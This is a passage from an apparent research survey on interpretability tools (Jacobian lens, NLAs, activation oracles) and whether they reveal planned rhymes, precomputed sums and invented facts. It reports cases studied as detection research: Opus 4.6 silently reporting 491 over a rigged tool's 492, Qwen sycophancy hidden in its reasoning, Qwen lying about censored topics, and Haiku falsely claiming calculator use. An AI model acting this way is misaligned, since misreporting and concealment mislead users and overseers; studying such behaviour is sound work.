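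### Planned rhymes in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens offers a reading of planned rhymes that is much harder to attribute to guessing. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final-layer vectors, at the same token and at all later ones, and average the result over a thousand passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

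$W_U$ is again the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The average includes effects on later tokens, so the lens can rank a word highly even if the model won't write it until the end of the line. $J_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, so the lens cannot itself compute what rhymes with "night".

The example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the next line, the lens shows "fight", and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then exchanged "fight" for "light" inside the model. They took the lens's vectors for the two words as the columns of a matrix *V*, measured how much of each the activation contained, and swapped the two amounts:

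$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \rightarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the two amounts *c*, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation is unchanged. After the swap, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

This is better evidence of planning than the mouse experiment in two ways. The new ending still rhymes, and the word before it changed to "morning", which suits the ending, although the researchers hadn't injected that word. Improvisation doesn't predict this effect on intermediate words. But the changed word comes immediately before the rhyme, so the example demonstrates planning only one word ahead. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so the example can't show that the plan was already in use at the line break. It is also only one couplet, and a soldier marching into the night suggests a fight, which is a hint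 the lens can't use but researchers could when choosing an example.

In a comparison of lenses on more couplets, researchers collected prompts whose planned rhymes they already knew, and checked whether each rhyme ranked near the top at the newline in any layer. The Jacobian lens found the rhymes substantially more often than the logit lens did. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's next token from each layer, found almost none. This makes sense, because the token right after a newline reveals little about how the line will end, and on one couplet the tuned lens mostly predicted whitespace. The researchers also removed each lens's vector for the unstated word in several kinds of task, including couplets, and the model's predictions shifted more when the vector came from the Jacobian lens.

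One experiment in the same work returns to the carrot couplet in Opus 4.6. An automated investigator judged four claims about the model's planning, using readings from the Jacobian lens, an NLA or the features that a sparse autoencoder learns from activations. It scored about as well with the lens as with the NLA, which suggests the lens picks up something about the planned rhyme in Opus 4.6 too. However, the correct answers came from the NLA study, and the investigator could see the finished couplet with "rabbit" in it, so the scores don't independently confirm the plan.

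The researchers also built a hybrid called the oracle lens, which describes an activation in ten short phrases. As in an NLA, one model proposes text and another turns it back into vectors, but the second model is fixed before the first trains against it, so the second can't adapt to invented details. The researchers suspect that this makes confabulation less likely, but the method explains only 31% of the variance, by a somewhat different measure. One of their nine examples is a reading from Claude Haiku 4.5 at the newline after "night," but they didn't measure how often the oracle lens finds the planned rhyme.

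### Gemma and Llama

Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a public demonstration that lets anyone try an NLA on a couplet. It includes a poetry example and covers Gemma 3 27B at layer 41 and Llama 3.3 70B at layer 53. Nobody seems to have published a quantitative test of either model's NLA on rhymes. The user report *Some observations about NLA explanations* finds that explanations from the open models mostly describe surface properties of the text, and that the published Claude examples seem much better. Researchers selected the Claude examples for a paper, so selection may explain part of the difference.

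The two open models make a good pair for a test because they differ in how much they use the rhyme information at the newline. Ma and Rui found that Gemma 3 27B relies on it, while Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the hosted Llama model, hardly uses it. The Gemma NLA also reads a layer well after the switch, around layer 30, from relying on the rhyme word to relying on the newline.

If both NLAs' explanations included the right rhyme at the newline, a reader couldn't tell from them which model uses it there. If only the Gemma NLA's explanations did, that would suggest that explanations reflect what a model uses, though the Gemma NLA might simply be better. Neuronpedia (2026) allows each user 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so testing a few hundred couplets would take an afternoon.

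## Arithmetic: answers computed before they are written

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the rough size and the last digit of a sum before it writes the answer. On one transcript, an NLA seems to have reported an answer that Opus 4.6 had worked out in advance. Activation oracles for Qwen3 models failed a similar test, though the target model may have been unable to solve some of the problems.

### Rough size and last digit

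Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Two sets of features work in parallel, and their results combine to give 95. One set estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other set finds the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

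The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text with no visible sum. For example, it is active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year of publication. The journal started around 1960, so the model can get the year by adding the volume number to 1959, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good causal evidence because the citation stayed the same while the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

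Haiku can also use a result without writing it. It completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". The features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the next token, and when the context shows that more steps follow, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Like Texas in the Dallas prompt, the 9 is an unwritten intermediate result, and it is just as easy to guess from the text.

Other models also seem to separate size from remainder. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix. They propose that the models add numbers by combining positions on it,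 much as one adds times on a clock. On a dial with ten digits, a number *a* sits at the angle

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{10}, \qquad \theta_a + \theta_b = \theta_{a+b}$$

If we ignore whole turns, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5.

An explainer applied partway through this process might therefore be right to report "a number near 92" or "ends in 5", though neither is the answer. Addition can also expose an explainer that guesses. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which isn't the method they found inside it. An explainer that reported carrying would probably be relying on the same general knowledge about how people add.

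### An answer of 491 when the tool returned 492

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In one transcript, a user told the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also instructed it to report results accurately.

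The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and attended back to that answer instead of the tool result. An NLA can't directly show what the model attended to, because each explanation describes a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model runs.

They then computed an attribution graph, which supported the account with one correction. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both its earlier result and the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. The earlier result had more influence.

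The tool's false result makes this a better test than the carrot couplet, because an explainer that only recovered nearby text would probably report 492. But the verbalizer could have recovered the original problem and solved it itself, since it started as a copy of a model that can evidently solve it. Finding 491 in the explanations of several tokens wouldn't rule this out, because the verbalizer could repeat the calculation wherever it can recover the problem.

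The graph is independent of the NLA and could have contradicted the explanations, but the researchers already knew what to look for and checked only this transcript. The graph also estimates the effects of features for the last two digits, not for the whole number 491. Suppressing those features and seeing whether the model switched to 492 would be a stronger test.

The explanations also mentioned deception and awareness of an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but the lack of any mention of deception at earlier tokens is weak evidence for it, because explanations can omit relevant content. In another of their experiments, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but explanations of the neighboring tokens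 didn't mention the suspicion.

The target model's mistakes would better test whether an explainer reads an answer or recalculates it. In what the researchers call "answer thrashing", Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations kept producing 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised math problems with incorrect labels. If an explainer reported 48 before the model had written it, recalculation from the text couldn't easily explain the report.

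### "10" and "12" for every problem

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B arithmetic problems with its written reasoning turned off, and asked an activation oracle which number Qwen was about to write. The oracle received activations from layer 32 of 64, taken either from the whole prompt or only from the control tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn.

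The oracle returned "10" for problems whose correct answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138 when asked whether the model was about to produce a number. When asked whether the model was planning to answer, it returned "12" for two of these problems and "123456789" for another. Jakkli and colleagues report that it repeated the same numbers even for 1 + 1.

The harder problems are poor evidence against the oracle because the published results list the correct answers but not Qwen's own. These problems involve nested brackets, multiplication and remainders, and a model of this size could easily get one wrong without written steps, in which case −8369 would never have been in its activations. A model can also write a number without calculating it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign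 of a calculation in the attribution graph.

Researchers should therefore compare the oracle's prediction with the number the model goes on to write, whether or not that number is correct. A benchmark by Bauer and colleagues includes a test of this kind, in which the oracle predicts the answer a model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning. Their arithmetic test is less suitable. They describe it as predicting the numbers involved in an equation from activations on that equation, so an oracle could do well by recovering the equation's text.

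The failure on 1 + 1 is harder to explain, since Qwen can surely answer it. The control tokens might still not have contained the answer, because an empty reasoning section follows them in Qwen's format and the model could do the sum there. But the results were no better when the oracle received the whole prompt, from which it could in principle have recovered the easy sum and solved it. This suggests that the oracle had trouble producing numbers at all, whatever the activations contained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes information that an activation represents from information that an oracle can put into words.

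Jakkli and colleagues similarly caution that the oracle may be consistently biased towards certain numbers, and that the right number could rank high among its possible answers without coming first. They didn't test this rigorously. One could test it by asking the oracle to choose between, say, 138 and 909. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a forced choice raised accuracy on every oracle tested, in some cases to more than double that of free text.

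### The same words after complete and incomplete problems

The same-token test from the first section uses neutral fragments of Qwen's reasoning on complete and incomplete problems. One problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, but its incomplete version gives only the floor area. Jakkli and colleagues compared three conditions.

| Problem | Words at the fragment | Oracle reports missing information |
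|---|---|---|
| Complete | Written by the model | 59% |
| Incomplete | Written by the model | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

In the last condition, the model reads the incomplete problem and reasons about it as usual, but the researchers insert the exact words from the complete run at the fragment. An oracle that recovers only those words must give the same answer in the first and last conditions, but one that detects the model's confusion should report missing information more often in the last condition.

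It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. Rewording the problems but leaving them incomplete lowered the rate from 78% to 57%, so the oracle seems to have responded mostly to wording. The oracle also never named the missing quantity, and it reported missing information in some complete problems.

Clues from earlier text remain, such as a complaint that a dimension is missing, so even a success might have come from text inversion. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles do significantly better on a related test, where the tokens are the same but the preceding context differs. The improvement suggests the oracles use more than the tokens at the point of reading, but the extra information could still come from earlier text.

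The activations at the fragments may also have lacked the information. Qwen may represent the missing width where it first detects the problem and attend back to it when needed, without carrying it through every neutral phrase. The inserted words may also make the model's state more like its state in the complete run. Training a simple classifier to distinguish the two conditions by their activations would help test these explanations, but replacing the activations to see whether the model's later confusion changes would be a better test.

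Researchers also differ over whether the model detects that something is missing. Jakkli and colleagues describe it as visibly confused, whereas Bauer and colleagues say that in their adapted version the model doesn't recognise the gap. They add in their post that oracles may be unable to extract the missing information at all. If the model hasn't detected the gap, there is no internal recognition of it for an oracle to report.

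They also suspect that Qwen's tendency to give a default answer lowered scores on this task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle gave both answers across the fragments, and a default answer wouldn't explain why it failed to name the missing quantity when it did report one.

### Signs of sycophancy

A dispute about default answers also affects the results on sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts, from a dataset of ethical judgements, in which a hint about the user's preference reliably changes Qwen's choice. Qwen then justifies the new choice in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without.

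They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic response gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen ordinary one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sycophantic}} > s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The oracle scored 0.60 when it received the model's whole response, where chance is 0.5. It scored only 0.55 at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give from the tokens immediately before the answer. A classifier trained on the same activations scored 0.77 on sycophancy, but this is probably too high because Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data.

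Bauer and colleagues got a much better result from the original oracle. On their sycophancy task, its accuracy was 0.50 because it kept answering "No", but its AUC was 0.83 when calculated from the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores. They attribute the earlier poor result from Jakkli and colleagues largely to this bias. However, Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC, which a constant bias doesn't lower if it is calculated from such scores. The bias can explain their result only if they calculated AUC from the oracle's final answers. Otherwise, the gap must come from differences in the prompts, models or activations.

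### Why the model says "Wait"

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider their work, and the text doesn't always show why. In one example, Qwen concludes that a result is −4006 and then writes, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such turns from arithmetic problems. They gave the oracle activations from the few tokens around each turn and asked it what the model was uncertain about, what information was missing and what alternatives the model was considering.

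The oracle gave a correct and specific answer on about 230 turns. Excluding those that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone leaves roughly 100. These are the experiment's best evidence that the oracle reads something beyond the text, but they make up only about 5% of the turns. Some may be lucky guesses, since arithmetic mistakes tend to be alike. Measuring how often the oracle's answer for one turn also fits a different turn would help show how many are. Some of the failures may not reflect a flaw in the oracle, because a model can write "Wait" before it has found an error.

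In 8 of the 15 edited runs from the first section, the oracle's update was correct but only repeated a nearby keyword. The oracle kept its old answer in 5 runs and gave a wrong new one in 2.

The short spans of tokens may have put the oracle at a disadvantage. On a backtracking task with Qwen3 8B, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle's average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it was given activations from fifty tokens instead of one. With fifty, it scored higher than Qwen3 8B did when answering the same question from the full text.

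But that version of Qwen hadn't been trained to answer such questions, and the oracle had. Bauer and colleagues also trained a fairer control model on the same task, giving it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of this early result to present it as strong evidence. If it holds up, their oracles would add little for someone who can already read the transcript.

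### Vague answers and narrower successes

Oracles can also avoid errors by giving vague responses. Across 77 readings from 33 varied problems, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's responses to be vague or generic. For example, while Qwen was checking a sum that came to −6474, the oracle described it as uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which is true of almost any model checking a sum.

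More specific answers were sometimes wrong. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's description of the model's reasoning was about how many eggs two hens had laid. Predicting a number avoids vagueness, because "10" is clearly wrong when the model writes "2".

The oracle did better when it had options to choose from. It picked the right description of a backtracking step in 66% of 15 multiple-choice questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same tokens, a difference of about three questions. It also beat a text-only model at predicting neighboring tokens in Qwen's reasoning, especially the preceding ones, where it scored 0.45 to the baseline's 0.20. This shows that the oracle extracts information from activations, but here it extracts text, as expected from its training. Its detection of weak steering towards a pirate is more interesting, because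 the steering wasn't apparent from the text.

Jakkli and colleagues say that they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things. They attribute the failures to current training methods rather than a fundamental limit, and suggest training oracles on reasoning and teaching them to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the work, recommends that future evaluations control for text inversion and run the oracle without activations.

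Their experiment on censored topics shows why the run without activations matters. Qwen models have learned facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but when asked about them, they either refuse to answer or lie. The researchers asked an oracle whether the target model was hiding information on three of these subjects. In total, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also scored 5 of 9. The oracle is itself a copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to reveal them.

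## Invented facts: states the explainer cannot know beforehand

An explainer can't supply an invented fact from its own training if only the target model has learned that fact. Patchscopes and an explainer trained on LatentQA data both scored zero on the hardest test of this kind. Activation oracles have since recovered some invented facts and secret words, but these were facts the target model had stored, not steps in its reasoning. Testing for a reasoning step is harder because models rarely combine two newly learned facts without writing out the steps.

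### Benchmarks that need no activations

Before inventing any facts, Li and colleagues checked whether existing benchmarks require activations. They took six sets of questions from earlier work on explainers, covering topics such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a text-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the target model the original text and the question.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, the LatentQA explainer and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the LatentQA explainer 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one output for every layer of the model and got credit if any output contained the answer.

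Li and colleagues then had their inversion model reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. With activations from every position, this method also averaged about 64%. The LatentQA explainer's score is therefore what we would expect if it worked by text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

These figures come from the May 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in September 2025 and is listed at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. The revision includes a rerun in which Patchscopes averages 49% on Llama instead of 38%. Li and colleagues attribute the change to non-determinism, because the rerun processed inputs one after another instead of on separate processors. But the score rose in all six categories, which looks more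 like a systematic difference between the runs than random variation. Patchscopes still averages less than the text-only baseline, so the main conclusion holds.

### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues invented 72 people to give the target model knowledge that the explainer lacked. Each person has a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these texts. The target model then received only "My name is" and a name, and the explainer had to identify the person's attributes from the resulting activations.

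The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- The fantasy version makes up the names and the attributes. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called Zephyrball.

The table shows accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

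| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA explainer's accuracy on countries fell from 72% in the original version to 3% in the shuffled one, apparently because it had been naming a country that suited the name. Li and colleagues also found that explainers given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had learned. Most of the 12% for Patchscopes comes from sports and board games. These categories have few plausible answers, and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

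The zero scores on the fantasy version are somewhat harsh. To score above zero, an explainer has to produce a word it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball", which is harder than detecting that the target model associates a person with a sport. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are real words.

The activations may also have lacked the answers. A model processing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" has no particular need to retrieve his favorite sport. In a follow-up with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target model's activations averaged only 25% accuracy.

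In that follow-up, Li and colleagues also trained the explainer on the fantasy world, then tested it on people left out of that training. The LatentQA explainer averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When the activations came from a target model that had not been trained on the fantasy world, the averages were 27% and 37%. An explainer that reported only what the target model had learned would have scored zero here. The 27% and 37% must come from the explainers' own training or from guessing among a few options, and they are the clearest evidence against both explainers.

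Building the explainer from an unrelated model could also separate the two models' knowledge, but this barely worked. A LatentQA explainer built from Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on Llama's activations in the six original categories, while one built from Llama scored between 41% and 84%.

### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues got better results with activation oracles. Their Taboo test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word such as "moon" without writing it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data. They trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, so its training data contained no information about which word belonged to which copy.

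The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle received activations from the whole prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a single token can work better. Bauer and colleagues later reported 46.6% with activations from a single token. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 94.3% were correct.

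In another test, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction but doesn't reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That seems wrong here, because anyone with the prompt can decode the instruction. Still, an oracle would probably struggle to recover the exact base64 string from activations and decode it.

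Karvonen and colleagues also built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%, although the choice of training data made no clear difference there. When the oracle was choosing between only two answers, it clearly beat Patchscopes on all four models.

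An accuracy of 14% is low but probably better than guessing. Often only three to five of the 100 people share an attribute, so giving the same common answer every time would typically score about 5%. The target models' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

These results suggest that broader training helps an explainer report facts it didn't already know, at least on open models. They don't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who tested other explainers on 8B models.

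### A stored fact and a reasoning step

Fine-tuning may make a secret unusually easy to read. Training on a narrow topic can shift a model's activations in a similar direction whatever the prompt, and an oracle could detect this shift almost anywhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues on such traces. The fine-tuning data for the Taboo models is 90% ordinary chat in order to weaken them.

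This precaution makes the 21% more impressive, but each Taboo model has only one secret, so even a faint constant shift in its activations could reveal it. Researchers can check for this by taking activations from conversations where the secret is irrelevant, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* does with replies to benign prompts. If an oracle names the secret word there too, it has found a lasting property of the fine-tuned model rather than something the model computed for that prompt.

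This problem affects PersonaQA less. One model stores facts about all 100 people, so a constant shift can't indicate which food belongs to which person. But the test still involves only one stored association. A model can process "My name is Maria Silva" without using her favorite food, and the experiment doesn't check whether changing that information would affect the output.

An oracle might be good at reporting what a model associates with a name but still miss a bridge entity that the model represents only briefly. Researchers need two-hop questions about invented facts to test for this.

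### Two new facts that models don't combine

Ideally, both facts would be invented. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They taught the models in separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, which makes Hay the bridge entity. For 450 of the 693 such chains, training also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn the skill. The other 243 were for testing.

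The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. In Llama and Qwen, the correct answer was no more probable than one taken at random from another question.

One possible reason is that the models identify Hay too late to look up her birthplace, as Biran and colleagues suspected in the John Lennon example. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained facts about marriages into Llama's early layers and facts about birthplaces into later ones, but this didn't help. They also trained the model to make the bridge entity readable with the logit lens at layer 10. This worked on the training questions but not on the test questions. If a model doesn't represent Hay when it processes the question, its activations contain no bridge entity for an explainer to find.

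Models did combine new facts to some extent when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. Neither setup tests an explainer well. The bridge entity is already in the text when the facts are in the prompt, and a model trained on both facts in one document can learn to link Russ directly to Showing without using Hay.

### Why the facts don't combine

Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay as a word to output, whereas looking up her birthplace requires representing Hay as an input. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested a similar idea in small models trained from scratch. A model learned single facts of the form *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*. The researchers then took the activation from which it predicted *b* and inserted it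 where the model would normally read *b*. For facts kept out of two-hop training, the model couldn't continue to *c*.

The proposed remedy is to add training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, *b* → *b*, called an identity bridge. With one type of first-hop relation, models trained this way answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly without having trained on any. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relation types rose to nine.

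But these correct answers don't require the model to compute *b*. Lin and colleagues explain them with a simplified model that just adds up a contribution from each input token:

$$f(X) = \sum_t E_{x_t} W_{\text{proj}}, \qquad W = E\,W_{\text{proj}}$$

$E_{x_t}$ is the vector for the token at position *t*, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ converts vectors into scores for possible answers. Each row of *W* therefore holds the scores that one token contributes. This model has no intermediate step in which to look up *b*. In the simplest case, training leads towards the solution of

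$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_*^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(X)_y - f(X)_{y'} \ge 1$$

for every training example *X* with correct answer *y* and every wrong answer *y′*. The nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is smaller when the rows share a few common patterns. The identity examples make *b* favor both *b* and *c*. Since *a* must also favor *b*, the cheapest solution gives it a similar row, and *a* comes to favor *c* as well. The model has formed a direct link from *a* to *c* during training. Lin and colleagues report that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned large models also coincide with such links. So even with invented facts, a correct answer doesn't show that the model represented the bridge entity while answering.

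Conversely, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that forms the bridge entity but can't use it. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and on many two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from that 95%, but accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen the second fact only on its own.

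The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5. After enough training, the researchers could replace its activation with one for the same entity from a different fact, and the model still answered correctly, so the failure seems to be in the later layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and the later layers only convert it into an output. They never learn to apply that fact to a bridge entity.

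Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the same four layers twice, so that the layers that read the facts also handle the second hop. Accuracy was then 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and 84% when both were. For a Llama-style model trained on natural language, the figures were 74% and 62%.

Keeping only correctly answered questions would therefore discard cases where the model represents the bridge entity but can't use it. But these mechanisms were found mainly in small models trained from scratch, and pretrained models may differ.

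In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a woman's new Japanese citizenship, and then asked questions that depended on them, such as who the head of state of her country is. The models answered about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts. In the layers that matter for the second hop, the activation at the end of the phrase describing her country had not moved closer to Japan.

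Replacing this activation with the unedited model's activation for "Japan" in a neutral sentence raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model can evidently perform the second hop if it gets the bridge entity in a usable form. Shi's repair therefore adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

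Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation at layer *t* at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]", and $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's activation for the new country. Adding a second penalty that keeps facts about other people unchanged raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

Changed facts about real people are awkward for testing explainers, though, because the old fact can persist in the target model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the activation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of cases. An explainer that named the old country might be relying on its own knowledge or correctly reading the target model. Invented people avoid this ambiguity because they have no old country.

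### One new fact and one familiar fact

Models are thus least reliable at combining the facts that best prevent guessing. An explainer can't infer Hay from Russ or Showing, but the target model probably hasn't combined the two facts either.

Balesni and colleagues also combined invented facts with facts the model should already know. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favorite programming language, and relied on it already knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out the steps. With 63 kinds of question about some 20 people each, this would give around 250 correct answers, enough for a useful test.

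The invented fact has to come first, because otherwise the explainer could guess the bridge entity as easily as Texas. A test could then go as follows:

1. Fine-tune two copies of the target model on the same texts mixed with ordinary chat, except that Nadia's favorite language is Scala in one copy and Python in the other.
2. In the Scala copy, replace the representation of Scala with that of Python where the model finishes reading about Nadia's favorite language. Keep the question if the answer changes from Odersky to Guido van Rossum, who created Python.
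3. Give an explainer trained only on the original model the activations from both unaltered copies, and ask it for the language.

Both copies read the same text, so an explainer that uses only the prompt and its own knowledge has no basis for outputting "Scala" for one and "Python" for the other. A constant trace of fine-tuning might reveal that the facts are about programming languages, but not which language is Nadia's. Step 2 also removes questions that the model answers through a direct link from Nadia to Odersky, because swapping the language wouldn't change those answers.

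If the activation already contained the answer, Odersky, an explainer could work backwards from it to Scala. Balesni and colleagues' prompts prevent this because they begin "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen" and only then ask something about the language. At the end of the first sentence, the prompt hasn't yet specified whether the question is about the language's creator or its release year. The model has only recalled a stored fact by that point, so the test also needs the swap to show that the later answer depends on that fact.

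If 20% is too low, Shi's training method could provide more cases, and Shi reports that it also improves results on this benchmark. But the method is designed to make the bridge entity's activation resemble the one the model has when it reads the entity's name, which might make it easier for an explainer to read than a state the model forms by itself.

No published test of an explainer seems to use this mixed design. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), which has one of the closest tests, trains small adapters that help a model describe its own activations. It tests whether the adapters can detect bridge entities when the model answers two-hop questions without written reasoning. However, the questions are about familiar facts, such as the capital of the country that the video game *Rainbow Six Siege* comes from, so the explainer could work out the country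 from the game's title.

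## Error rates, missed states and how to score a readout

None of the cases so far combines independent causal evidence for a state with a test that rules out the explainer inferring that state from the text. General measurements of reliability don't provide this combination, because most of them check what explainers claim about the text. They do show that many specific claims are false, that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a particular claim is true, and that an explainer can miss a state by reading the wrong layer.

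### The cases side by side

| State | Evidence that the model uses it | Explainer | Result | Inference from the text excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, such as Ingmar Bergman (Gemma 2) | None on these questions; interventions in other models | Patchscopes | Named on 48% to 65% of correctly answered questions | No |
| Bridge concept, such as "black hole" (five open models) | Exchanging concept vectors shifts answers, but the vectors come from the lens | Concept Lens | In the top ten on 37% or 55% of prompts, depending on the token-level lens | Mostly: the text suggests candidates, but the activation ranks them |
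| Planned "rabbit" (Claude Opus 4.6) | Feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku; in Opus, only steering with the NLA's own vectors | NLA | "Rabbit" recurs throughout the explanation | No |
| Planned "fight" (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | A swap with "light" changes the ending, using the lens's own vectors | Jacobian lens | "Fight" appears at the start of the next line | Largely: the lens can't work out rhymes |
| Precalculated 491 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Attribution graph for one transcript | NLA | 491, although the tool returned 492 | Copying the tool's output, yes; redoing the sum, no |
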